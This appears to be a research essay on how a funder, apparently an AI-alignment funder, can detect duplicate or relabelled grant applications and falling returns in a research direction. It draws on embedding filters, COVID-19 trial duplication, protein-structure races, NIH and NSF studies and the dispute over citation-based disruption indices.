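1. Set aside pairs that share an investigator. An applicant's resemblance to their own past work may be a sign of relabelling, but it says little about crowding.
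2. For each application, use embeddings to find the ten most similar others. This leaves at most 8,000 pairs, or 2.5 per cent of the total.
3. Have a language model compare the question, method, system and outcome in each remaining pair, and quote the text behind each match.
4. Ask two people who know the field to read the pairs that match on all four points. They should also read a random sample of the pairs that the model rejected and a few that the filter removed, to estimate how many near-duplicates were missed.

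The filter in the second step should be generous, like the cheap first pass that Silva used on conference papers.

The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, followed a similar order when they looked for papers that had been submitted twice. They started with 17,170 pairs of papers within the conference that shared an author, and used embeddings of titles and abstracts to narrow these to 6,061 (Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, 2026, *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*). GPT-5 then scored the full texts of each pair for overlap, from 0 to 5. Three people read the worst cases but had time for only 27 pairs. This exercise and comparisons with other venues led to 141 rejections, although the organisers thought there were probably thousands of violations. The organisers used the model's scores only to decide what to read first, because they had not yet tested them against human judgement.

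AAAI looked only at pairs with a shared author because it wanted to catch misconduct. A funder looking for crowding would need to change that part of the procedure and look at pairs with no shared author.

Three studies give a rough idea of how often a first filter is right. Staff at the NeurIPS conference compared titles and abstracts for another conference, AAAI, by counting the edits needed to turn one text into another. The biologist Harold Garner and his colleagues searched hundreds of thousands of US grant summaries (Physics Today, *Duplication of grant funding may have reached $70 million*, 2013). *Extent and nature of duplication in PROSPERO using COVID-19-related registrations* (Beresford, Walker and Stewart, 2022) compared plans for reviews of medical evidence, first by keyword and title and then by the medical list above.

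| First filter | Flagged | Confirmed by readers | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits between titles and abstracts (AAAI and NeurIPS) | 56 pairs | 54 | 96% |
| Similar titles (Beresford and colleagues) | 574 plans | 195 with a question in common | 34% |
| Similar grant summaries (Garner) | 1,300 summaries | Up to 334, in 167 suspicious pairs | At most 26% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies were designed to find different things. They also don't measure how many duplicates each filter missed. The filter in the AAAI case certainly missed some, since an embedding search of the same two conferences led to nine more rejections.

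### Why raw counts of duplicates mislead

If applications double from 800 to 1,600, the number of pairs roughly quadruples, to 1,279,200, and false matches rise to about 1,280. Real matches would also quadruple if the new applicants chose projects in the same way as the old ones, so duplicates would rise fourfold without any topic becoming more crowded relative to the others.

A better measure is the fraction of applications whose similarity to their *nearest neighbour*, the most similar other application in the round, exceeds a fixed threshold. The funder should set this threshold using rounds from before the programme, for example so that 5 per cent of applications in those rounds exceed it.

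The fraction still needs a correction for pool size, since an application in a larger round has more others to resemble. Suppose the earlier round had 400 applications and the new one has 800. If every pair has the same small, independent chance of exceeding the threshold, the expected fraction rises from 5 per cent to

1 − 0.95^(799/399) = 9.8 per cent.

A result of 10 per cent would therefore not be concerning, but 20 per cent would be equivalent to 10.5 per cent in a round of 400, which is about twice the old level.

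In practice the chances are not independent, because applications come in clusters. The funder can avoid assuming independence by drawing 400 applications at random from the new round, calculating the fraction among those alone, and averaging over several hundred draws. To study one direction, it should draw the same number of that direction's applications from each round. Otherwise the fraction will also rise whenever the direction's share rises, and the funder will count the same signal twice.

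The similarity threshold must be strict because each application is compared with every other. With a false-match rate of one in a thousand pairs, 55 per cent of the applications in a round of 800 would have at least one false match. To keep that share to 5 per cent in a round of 400, the false-match rate can be no higher than about one in 7,800 pairs.

The similarity threshold must also suit the embedding model. *HindSight* (2026) reports that SPECTER2, a model trained on scientific papers, gives AI texts similarity scores that cluster between 0.91 and 0.98, and it uses a threshold of 0.96. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore match almost everything. AAAI could use 0.9 only because it had rescaled each venue's scores to run from 0 to 1, and Wagstaff and colleagues warn that such scores are not comparable between venues. They would not be comparable between funding rounds either, so a funder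 should keep the raw scores and use the same model and the same part of the application in every round.

### Hydroxychloroquine trials

Clinical trial registers can reveal duplication early, because researchers usually list a trial before they have results. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Janiaud, Axfors and colleagues, 2020) found 683 trials of COVID-19 treatments and preventive measures from the first 100 days of 2020. Of these, 110 tested hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. Four of the hydroxychloroquine trials planned to enrol more than 5,000 people each, and 104 were smaller. Researchers registered 86 of the smaller trials after the first large one.

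The smaller trials had a median target of 334 participants, but together they sought about 75,000, nearly as many as the four large trials. Not all of them were duplicates. For instance, 21 tested whether the drug prevented infection rather than whether it helped patients, and a structured comparison would have separated the two kinds of trial.

By 9 April, anyone counting registrations could have seen that hydroxychloroquine trials were piling up. Eight weeks later, on 5 June, the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British trial, stopped enrolling patients for the drug because it had not reduced deaths, as *COVID-19 therapeutics* recounts. The case for coordination would have been the same if the drug had worked, since a large trial would have settled that question too.

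The small trials added little to the eventual answer. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* (Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021) combined 26 hydroxychloroquine trials, using published and unpublished results requested from investigators around the world. Two large trials supplied about two thirds of the patients. The odds of death were 11 per cent higher with the drug (95 per cent confidence interval, 2 to 20 per cent).

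Many other trials produced nothing public. In *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials*, Fincham, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2024) followed 192 randomised treatment trials of hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine, all registered by the end of 2021. By October 2022, 70 per cent had no public results, and investigators had withdrawn, suspended or terminated 36 per cent. Researchers registered eight of the trials after a major review in February 2021 concluded that no further trials should be run.

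Counting trials also understated the problem. An analysis by the news site STAT and the start-up Applied XL, reported in Managed Healthcare Executive, found that these two drugs accounted for a sixth of COVID-19 trials but over a third of the planned patients (237,000 of 685,000). Willing patients were scarce, so the share of patients was a better measure of how much these trials could hinder trials of other treatments. An alignment funder could similarly weight applications by the money or computing time they request.

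Researchers also repeated reviews of the evidence. Beresford and colleagues examined 1,054 review plans on a public register and found that 138, or 13 per cent, duplicated a plan already visible there. The rate was 20 per cent for reviews of treatments and about 7 per cent for epidemiology. Fourteen of the duplicate treatment reviews were on hydroxychloroquine. None of the 29 plans on rehabilitation was a duplicate.

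For 85 of the 138 duplicates, authors answered no to the register's question about whether a similar review existed. Of the 18 in this group who replied to a survey, ten had found reviews on the same subject but thought their own was different. The other eight said they had searched and found nothing, though some had used search terms as broad as "COVID-19". The survey had only 41 replies in all, but it suggests that a funder should not rely on applicants to report overlap.

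### Races between structural biologists

Research on protein structures gives a rare estimate of how often teams unknowingly do the same project. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules, and journals require them to deposit each result in a shared archive called the Protein Data Bank. The archive usually keeps a deposit hidden for two to six months, until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases where separate teams had deposited the same molecule before a competitor's result became public. They found 1,611 such cases between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5 per cent.

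This figure is a lower bound on parallel work because it leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything. It also comes from a field with unusually well-defined questions. Alignment questions are less well defined, so exact duplicates are probably rarer, and they are harder to recognise.

Publishing second harms a team less than scientists fear. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected the second paper to receive 59 per cent fewer citations than the first, but it received only 21 per cent fewer. They also estimated a 27 per cent chance that a rival would publish first after they had submitted a paper, but the actual figure was about 3 per cent. Teams still pursue popular projects despite these exaggerated fears.

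The evidence for that comes from a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom*, in which Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only what researchers could have known beforehand. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished them over two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

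Hill and Stein tested whether quality was lower for more promising proteins because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at government-funded groups that were set up to cover a wide variety of structures and cared less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less steeply as a protein's promise rose, which suggests that competition caused much of the decline elsewhere. Redoing a structure costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 improving rushed ones. Duplication can therefore waste more than the second team's budget, because it can also make the first team's work worse.

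### Waste, replication and parallel attempts

Some near-duplicates are worth funding. *Redundant trials can be prevented* calls a trial wasteful if it yields no robust new knowledge that could justify its risks and costs. A funder can apply the same idea to two similar proposals by asking two questions:

- If the first project got a clear answer, would the second still be worth paying for?
- If the first project failed to get an answer, would the second still have a reasonable chance?

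Funding two similar projects is justified if the second is a planned replication or a useful parallel attempt. In a planned replication, the team names the result it will check, explains why that result is in doubt, and states in advance what finding would count against it. A useful parallel attempt has some way to succeed where the first project fails. If the second project is neither, the funder should choose the better proposal or ask the teams to work together.

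Once the large trials were under way, another small hydroxychloroquine trial in hospital patients would have failed on both questions. A trial in outpatients could have passed on the first question, since Axfors and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to outpatients. In the autoencoder example, a second team training the same autoencoders would probably fail for the same reason as the first team, but a team using simple classifiers might succeed.

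The funder should apply the test to whole groups of similar proposals, because a single duplicate does not make a direction oversubscribed. In the earlier model, where teams share a method that may not work, the second and third teams were still worth funding, but the fourth was not. A cluster of four near-duplicates is therefore much more worrying than two separate pairs.

Applicants should have to justify repeating earlier work. Beresford and colleagues found 138 duplicate plans, of which only 33 mentioned the earlier reviews and only four gave a reason for repeating them.

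### Machine-written proposals

Language models can make proposals more alike, and they make it easier to submit many of them. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on similarity, using applications and awards at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). The study estimated how much of each abstract a language model had written or revised, and measured the abstract's average distance from those the same agency had funded the year before. When comparing each investigator only with themselves, it found that awards with heavy use of language models ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those with light use at NSF, and about 4 points lower at NIH.

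Polished prose might explain this, so Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The wording changed substantially but the average distance hardly changed, which suggests that the ideas themselves had become more conventional. They stress that the finding is a correlation. The average distance could also stay the same even if rewriting brought some pairs of proposals closer together. A funder can run the same test on its nearest-neighbour measure by having a model rewrite the applications from an old round. If more of them then exceed the threshold, the threshold is too low for machine-written text.

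Applicants who ask a language model for ideas may also receive similar ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports average embedding similarities of 71 to 82 per cent between different models' answers to open-ended questions. More varied prompts may not solve this, since *IDEAFix* (2026) found that they made individual ideas more novel but left the models' ideas as a whole similar to one another. Qiu argues that embedding scores overstate the similarity because models express similar content with different words and structures, but those differences matter little to a funder, who cares about the content.

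*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) describes a system that generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and kept only about 5 per cent after using embeddings to remove duplicates. Experts then judged that 24 per cent of 50 machine-written research documents copied or borrowed heavily from existing work, although the system's own check against published papers had discarded only about 1 per cent of its proposals.

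Newer AI systems may copy less from the literature. In *IdeaTaste*, machine-written proposals overlapped less with earlier papers than human papers from 2026 did, mainly because the human papers more often reused an earlier approach or research plan. The machine-written proposals could still resemble each other, so a funder should compare applications in a round with one another as well as with published papers.

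One person who submits many applications can also distort measures of duplication. In July 2025 NIH announced a limit of six applications a year per principal investigator, after finding that AI tools had enabled some to submit more than 40 in a single round. It also said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. Forty applications from one person form 780 pairs with each other and can noticeably raise a topic's share. A funder without a cap can limit the distortion by including at most one application per investigator in each random draw.

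A cap on proposals per investigator would not stop forty investigators from each submitting a version of the same machine-generated idea. The wording would probably differ, so the funder would have to compare the proposals' questions and methods to find the duplicates.

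## Telling new work from relabelled work

Some applicants *relabel* work they would have done anyway, describing it in the terms of the funding call. For example, a team that compresses image classifiers to run on hospital scanners might respond to a call on interpretability by proposing to study "sparse, interpretable features for safe AI". The title and abstract use the programme's terms, but the methods, datasets, references and collaborators are the same as in the team's last five papers. Relabelling need not be dishonest, since the team may believe its work is relevant, and may be right.

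Applicants have good reasons to relabel their work. According to *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024), proposals with an above-average chance of funding contained 1.4 to 2.0 times the average percentage of promotional words. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that framing helps win funding. A call with starred areas also shows applicants which topics to mention. In computing, *Industry-academia research collaboration and knowledge co-creation* (2022) describes repackaging as a recurring problem. Companies ask researchers to redo years-old work in a newer technology, and researchers present their own old concepts in new terms.

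### Change in vocabulary and change in substance

A funder can look for relabelling by comparing each proposal with the applicant's last five or so papers, once for vocabulary and once for substance.

Before the call opens, the funder lists about 20 terms from it that were uncommon in the field's earlier abstracts. The *vocabulary score* is the fraction of these terms that appear in the proposal's title and abstract, minus the average fraction in the titles and abstracts of the past papers.

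To measure substance, the funder lists the proposal's methods, its datasets and models, its references, and its collaborators, then works out what fraction of each is new to the applicant. The *substance score* is the average of the four fractions. A language model can make the lists if people check a sample.

References need a stricter rule, because even a specialist who stays on one topic cites recent papers for the first time. A reference should count as new only if it belongs to a group of papers, none of which the applicant has cited before. *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) used groups of this kind, built from citation links, to follow the topics of British grant-holders. Comparing the journals or conferences an applicant cites would be simpler but would work badly in machine learning, where nearly everyone cites the same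 few conferences.

Suppose three teams apply to the programme, which funds work on sparse autoencoders. The relabeller is the hospital-scanner team. The switcher has worked on speech recognition and now wants to train autoencoders on an open chat model. The specialist has published on autoencoders for three years.

| | Relabeller | Switcher | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme terms in past abstracts (average) | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
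| Programme terms in the proposal | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Vocabulary score | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| New methods | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New datasets and models | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| References in new groups | 6 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| New collaborators | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Substance score | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

*An invented example.*

Proposals with a high vocabulary score and a low substance score deserve a closer look. The funder needs both scores because the relabeller resembles the switcher in vocabulary and the specialist in substance. The specialist's work has actually changed slightly more than the relabeller's. To decide what counts as a low substance score, the funder can score each applicant's most recent paper as if it were the proposal, which shows how much their work ordinarily changes from one paper to the next.

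The vocabulary score also needs a correction for fashions in wording. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports how often new NIH awards used any of 235 terms, many of them about equity and under-represented groups. The share of awards containing at least one term rose from 6.4 per cent in 2015 to 15.8 per cent in 2024. Even among awards to the same investigators, the share rose by 9.7 percentage points, which suggests that much of the change was in how people wrote. A funder can correct for this by subtracting the average change in vocabulary among similar researchers who did not apply.

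Some applicants have too few papers to compare. The funder should record their scores as unknown, because scoring their past vocabulary as zero would make every new researcher look like a switcher or a relabeller.

### How relabelling distorts the other counts

Suppose that 40 of 400 applications concerned a topic before a programme named it, and 160 of 800 did afterwards. The topic's apparent share has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. But if 90 of the 160 are relabelled projects that belong elsewhere, only 70 teams are working on the topic. Its true share has fallen to just under 9 per cent, although the number of teams has risen by three quarters. A funder who relied on the apparent share might close a topic that still needed people.

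Relabelling also hides how little new effort the money funded. Suppose 30 of the remaining 70 teams are switchers and 40 are specialists, and the funder supports one application in ten from each group at £300,000 per grant. It spends £4.8 million on 16 grants. Nine of these, worth £2.7 million, go to relabelled projects, and three go to teams that have changed direction, so the programme has spent £1.6 million for each team it moved. The other four go to specialists, and may fund useful extra work but don't bring anyone new into the topic.

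Relabelling also distorts the other indicators. Relabelled proposals share the programme's wording, so embeddings may place them close together even when their questions differ. Researchers who relabel their work also keep citing their old literatures, which can make a direction's citations look more widely spread than they are.

The clearest evidence that the number of projects counted in a field depends on how they are worded comes from a funder that removed words rather than adding them. In 2025 NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" (about diversity, equity and inclusion) taken out of awards that did not support DEI activities. NIH uses software to sort awards into spending categories by their text. Xie and colleagues followed 37,790 continuing awards through these edits. Among projects in the minority health research category, 99.4 per cent of those with an unchanged summary stayed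 in it, compared with only 15.7 per cent of those whose new summary no longer named a racial or ethnic population. The projects in this second group kept their funding.

Reviewers examined a random 50 of the projects that had lost the category after an edit to their summaries, and judged that 42 had met its definition the year before. They also compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects and found that 49 of the edits had changed the stated aims as well as the names. Xie and colleagues therefore can't say whether the research itself changed, and the same uncertainty applies to a proposal that uses new words. Xie and colleagues also describe a 2003 case in which members of Congress questioned certain NIH grants and the investigators removed words that critics might search for. After that, keyword searches could no longer show whether funding for the topic had fallen.

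### The price of changing direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that money does not move researchers easily, so a funder cannot assume that most of a surge is real. He studied NIH calls that set aside money for a narrow topic, and inferred from scientists' decisions to apply how much funding they would want in return for changing their work. In his summary, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), he puts the price of a 30 per cent change at roughly $4 million, but the calls he studied offered only $2 million to $3 million in total. According to an abstract of the 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

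Scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on a call's similarity to their earlier work than on its size, as the American Economic Association illustrates with one of Myers's charts. UK AISI's 60 alignment grants averaged at most £450,000. Changing direction may be easier in AI than in biomedicine, because researchers can often keep the same computers and much of the same code. Even so, when modest grants suddenly attract many applications, a funder should suspect that many come from people who were already close to the topic or have changed only their vocabulary.

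Three later studies also followed researchers' publications after targeted grants. Mancuso and Broström's *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026) covers calls from a Swedish foundation, and RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* covers Norway and Switzerland. The third is Madsen and Nielsen's British study.

| Study | Researchers | Evidence of direction | Result |
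|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | Applicants to targeted NIH calls | Subject headings of their papers | Winners moved closer to the call than losers did, but the effect faded after four to five years |
| Mancuso and Broström | Applicants to 21 Swedish calls | Words in titles and abstracts | Winners and losers moved towards the call equally |
| Madsen and Nielsen | 10,475 British grant-holders | Groups of papers linked by citations | Holders of targeted grants shifted more than others, but both tended to drift back |
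| RoRI | Norwegian and Swiss grant-holders | All their publications | No clear difference between targeted and open grants |

None of these studies found a large and lasting change of direction. Myers's design best isolates the effect of winning funding, because he compared proposals of equal quality whose chances of funding differed only with NIH's budget.

The Swedish result is the easiest to explain as relabelling. An earlier draft, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), covers 1,234 applications, 152 of which won grants. Over the next five years, the applicants' papers moved towards the text of the call by 0.12 standard deviations more than those of similar researchers who had not applied. The figure was almost the same for rejected applicants alone. Mancuso and Broström think writing an application gives people new ideas and contacts, which is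 plausible. But their measure compares words, so researchers who merely kept using the call's language in their abstracts would also appear to have moved. People who were already changing direction may also have been more likely to apply, and Mancuso and Broström do not claim in the published version to have ruled this out.

A funding call that mostly attracts people already working near the topic can still be good value. Myers found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset by the productivity of the scientists who apply. But the funder would be wrong to treat their applications as evidence of new effort.

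### Nanotechnology, Alzheimer's disease and AI safety

Nanotechnology is the best-known example of a label that spread faster than the work it first described. The United States announced a national nanotechnology initiative in 2000. *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003) quoted Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to the subject, as saying that scientists were doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science and using the name to dress it up. In Soft Machines' *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a physicist is tempted to say that if nanotechnology funding dried up, everyone would simply relabel their work again. Both are informed opinions, but neither includes a count of relabelled projects.

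Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, offer a more sympathetic account. They call nanotechnology an *umbrella term*, which links varied lines of research to a promise policymakers are willing to fund. The money can help build a productive field, and the promise puts pressure on researchers to do relevant work. Nanotechnology became an established field under that name. Applicants who only relabel their work in a programme's first round may therefore have changed the work itself by the third, so a funder should score the same applicants again before drawing conclusions.

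Alzheimer's research shows how hard it can be to classify a single case. *The Alzheimer's Gamble* (Kaiser, Science, 2018) reports that Congress tripled NIH's annual budget for Alzheimer's and related dementias in three years, to $1.9 billion. The article opens with Darren Baker, a molecular biologist who had studied cancer and the ageing of cells. Faced with poor odds of a cancer grant, he gave mice with an Alzheimer's-like illness a drug that kills aged cells, and the drug reduced their memory loss. The result helped him win his first independent NIH grant, from the institute on ageing.

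Baker kept his method and much of his expertise, but the disease, the animals and the result were new to him. A reviewer who looked only at what he kept might call him a relabeller. He would probably have a middling substance score, and he was the kind of newcomer NIH wanted. We can't tell from one success story how many other entrants changed their work as much as he did.

The evidence for AI safety is also anecdotal. Critics use the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary machine-learning progress as safety work, but complaints about some papers don't show what fraction of a funder's applications are relabelled. The second pass of Silva's classification of conference papers rejected 31 per cent of the candidate safety papers. This is only a hint, because many of the rejected papers may never have been presented as safety research. A funder can get a better estimate by scoring its own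 applications.

### What a strict filter would cost

A funder could reject every proposal with a high vocabulary score and a low substance score, but it would lose some good ones. A statistician who has spent years on dictionary learning, an older technique closely related to sparse autoencoders, might never have used the programme's terms before. Her proposal would get the same scores as a relabeller's, although her work belongs to the direction. Newcomers also have to borrow a field's vocabulary before they can do much work in it. It is therefore safer to use the scores to correct the count than to reject proposals. The funder can report the topic's share with and without the flagged proposals, and have someone read those proposals for relevance.

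When researchers really do switch topics, their new work tends to have less impact the further it is from their earlier work. Ryan Hill and colleagues found this "pivot penalty" in a study of 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that the penalty appeared across fields and career stages and has grown over time. It also reports *Nature*'s view that science should encourage such moves. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data but raises other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

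A funder that judged its grants by early citations might therefore conclude that relabellers had been a better investment than switchers. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) supports the view that the best way to promote a topic is to fund people already working on it. This is reasonable for a young direction with few teams, but less so for a crowded one. In the earlier example of a shared method that might not work, the fourth team added only 4.3 percentage points to the chance of a solution. A newcomer in its place, with an unrelated method and a 10 per cent chance of success (half that of the first specialist team), would have added 6.1 points.

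### Checks that are harder to fake

Once applicants know about the substance score, some will tailor their proposals to it. They can replace half the reference list in an afternoon, or in minutes with a language model. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (2026) found that computer and information science was among the NSF areas with the largest rise in signs of machine-assisted wording. Adding a well-known collaborator may take only an email. A team that is really changing direction usually has to give something up. It is harder to invent a convincing answer to "What will you stop doing if we fund this?" or a budget that includes a new hire.

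The best check is to look at what researchers produce after the grant. *Untangling the Web of E-Research* (2009) compared the titles of 341 NSF-funded computing projects with those of published articles on the same subject. "Collaborative" was the fourth most common term in the grant titles but fairly rare in the article titles. The study did not match individual grants to the papers they produced, but a funder can do so, and can score the substance of each grant's first preprint, dataset or code release against the applicant's work from before the call.

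A funder should look at everything the researcher publishes, including papers that do not credit the grant. RoRI found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, while the same researchers' wider output shifted much less. Whether such a gap suggests relabelling depends on how much of the laboratory's money comes from the grant. If the grant supplies a fifth of the money and two of the laboratory's next ten papers are on the new topic, the funder got the work it paid for. If the grant supplies half the money and still only two papers are on the topic, some of the grant probably paid for the laboratory's existing work.

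Records made for other purposes are harder still to manipulate. Xie and colleagues compared grant summaries with enrolment in the linked clinical trials. When a grant's title mentioned Black populations, the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher than in trials whose grants did not mention them. When only the rest of the summary mentioned them, the difference was 30 points. A funder might therefore give more weight to programme terms in a title than in an abstract. In AI research, the nearest equivalents to enrolment records are code histories and logs of which models a team ran.

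Such records are often missing. For 27 of the 50 randomly chosen projects that had lost NIH's category, reviewers found no usable evidence of what the researchers had done since. A funder should expect a large "unknown" group and report its size. First outputs usually appear too late to inform the next call, but they can still show how many of the proposals flagged in the first round were relabelled, so the funder can correct its thresholds for later calls.

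## Measuring whether each new paper adds less

Even an accurate count of the teams in a direction doesn't show how much each one adds, so a funder also has to look for signs of falling returns in their papers. Most measures capture *novelty*, meaning how much a paper differs from earlier work. Novelty is only loosely related to value, because a paper can be unusual but useless, or can settle an important question with a familiar method. Where researchers share a benchmark, a funder can measure the improvement in score per paper, which is closer to value.

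### Four ways to measure novelty

The best-known measure looks at which journals a paper cites together. Uzzi and colleagues introduced it in 2013, using the reference lists of nearly 18 million articles, as *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) recounts. The analyst lists every pair of journals in a paper's references and counts how often all papers published that year cite the two together. Shuffling the citations at random many times shows how often this would happen by chance. *Displacing Science* (2024) gives the score for each pair as

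z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is the variation between shuffles. If papers cite two journals together 40 times, and chance would produce 100 with a standard deviation of 15, then z is −4 and the pair is unusual.

A paper's median z measures how conventional it is, and its 10th-percentile z measures how novel it is. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) calls a paper highly novel if its 10th-percentile z is below zero. A paper that cites five journals has ten pairs, so two very unusual pairs are enough to make it highly novel.

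Part of the signal comes from the journals themselves. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* describes a later analysis, using a related statistic, in which *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* accounted for 9.4 per cent of all unusual combinations. Most machine learning papers cite the same few conferences, so an alignment funder could use groups of related papers instead of journals, as in the test for relabelling.

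A second measure looks for *first-time combinations*. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) checks whether a paper is the first to connect two concepts. The analyst tags every paper with concepts from a fixed list and keeps a record of all the pairs that have appeared. The simplest score is then

new pairs = number of concept pairs in the paper that no earlier paper contains.

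The two measures complement each other because a paper can make a new connection without citing an unusual pair of journals, and vice versa. But relabelled work scores very well on the measure of new connections. The hospital-scanner team that borrowed a programme's vocabulary would probably be the first to combine "medical scanner" with "sparse autoencoder", so its work would look highly original.

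The third measure is the distance from the nearest earlier paper in an embedding space:

distance = 1 − highest cosine similarity to any earlier paper.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the closest earlier paper has a similarity of 0.93, the distance is 0.07. This is the nearest-neighbour calculation described for applications, except that it compares a paper with earlier work instead of with others in the same round. The archive of earlier work should include preprints and forum posts. Otherwise a paper may look new only because its predecessor is missing.

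The *disruption index* uses later papers instead of earlier ones. It treats a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its sources, which suggests that they no longer needed the older work. The analyst sorts the later papers into three groups:

- *A* papers cite the paper but none of its sources.
- *B* papers cite both the paper and at least one of its sources.
- *C* papers cite at least one of its sources but not the paper.

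The index is then

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C),

and runs from −1 to 1. With 30 papers in the first group, 10 in the second and 60 in the third, it is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2.

| Measure | What it needs | When a funder can read it | A common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual journal pairs | Reference list and a table of pair counts | Publication day, using last year's table | Reflects where people publish |
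| First-time combinations | Text, a list of concepts and past pairs | Publication day | Rewards new vocabulary |
| Distance from nearest paper | Title, abstract and an archive | Publication day | Falls as the archive grows |
| Disruption index | References and later citations | Usually after five years | Falls as reference lists lengthen |

Only the first three measures can give an early warning. A paper published in January 2027 would not have its usual five-year disruption score until 2032. A funder could also apply the second and third measures to proposals, before any paper exists.

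### The dispute over declining disruption

The disruption index still matters to funders because the most widely reported claim that papers add less than they used to is based on it. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Nature* and concluded that disruptiveness had fallen sharply since the 1950s. The finding reached congressional hearings and White House speeches, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, reports that large studies of science and technology consistently find a decline. Some of the work it lists doesn't rely on citation data, including an analysis of recordings of forró, a Brazilian style of music.

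One criticism of the formula is that reference lists have grown much longer, which pushes the index towards zero (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023, *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*). Suppose the paper in the example above had also cited a famous article that 900 other later papers cite. Those 900 papers would join the third group, and the index would drop from 0.2 to 20 / 1,000 = 0.02, although the paper's influence on later research would be the same. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, so this dilution has become much more likely.

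The same researchers tested the idea in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). From 2011 the journal *PNAS* published some articles in a longer, online-only format but reviewed them in the same way as the others. These articles averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references explained essentially all of the difference. In a simulated citation network, the decline also reversed once reference lists stopped growing. Petersen and colleagues also analysed 7.8 million real articles from 1995 to 2015. After they controlled for the number of references, the remaining trend was tiny, and slightly upward in the later years.

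In a separate criticism, published as a comment in *Nature* on 12 August 2026, Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that database errors had produced most of the decline. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the maximum score of 1 once another paper cites it, because the database lists no sources that the citing paper could also cite. The original data contained about 970,000 papers with this score, mostly because their references were not recorded. The Economist reports that when the critics checked a random sample, 93 per cent of the papers did have references, which the database had missed. These errors were more common for older papers, which made the past look more disruptive. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Holst works, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

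Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Nature* the same day. INSEAD, Park's business school, says that one in five works in the critics' dataset was not research. The dataset included editorials, obituaries and children's books, which often really have no references. In an earlier preprint answering the same critics, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park and his co-authors looked up the 100 papers that the critics had checked. Web of Science, the main database for the 2023 study, contained 48 of them and had references for 45. The study had already excluded the three without references.

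The preprint also repeats the analysis using the critics' choice of database and excluding papers that lack references. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In a regression on the original data that adjusts for missing references, the index fell by 0.082, nearly as much as the 0.091 gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

This is a good answer to the claim that missing references explain everything, but a weaker one to the criticism about longer reference lists. Petersen and colleagues note that most scores lie very close to zero, so a small change in the index can move a paper many percentile points. Park and colleagues also tried a version of the index without the third group of papers, *C*, which longer reference lists inflate most. This version fell in the real data but stayed flat when they shuffled the citations. Petersen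 and colleagues object that even this version responds to changes in citing habits, such as more self-citation. Citation patterns have probably changed, but it is unclear how much of the change reflects less original research.

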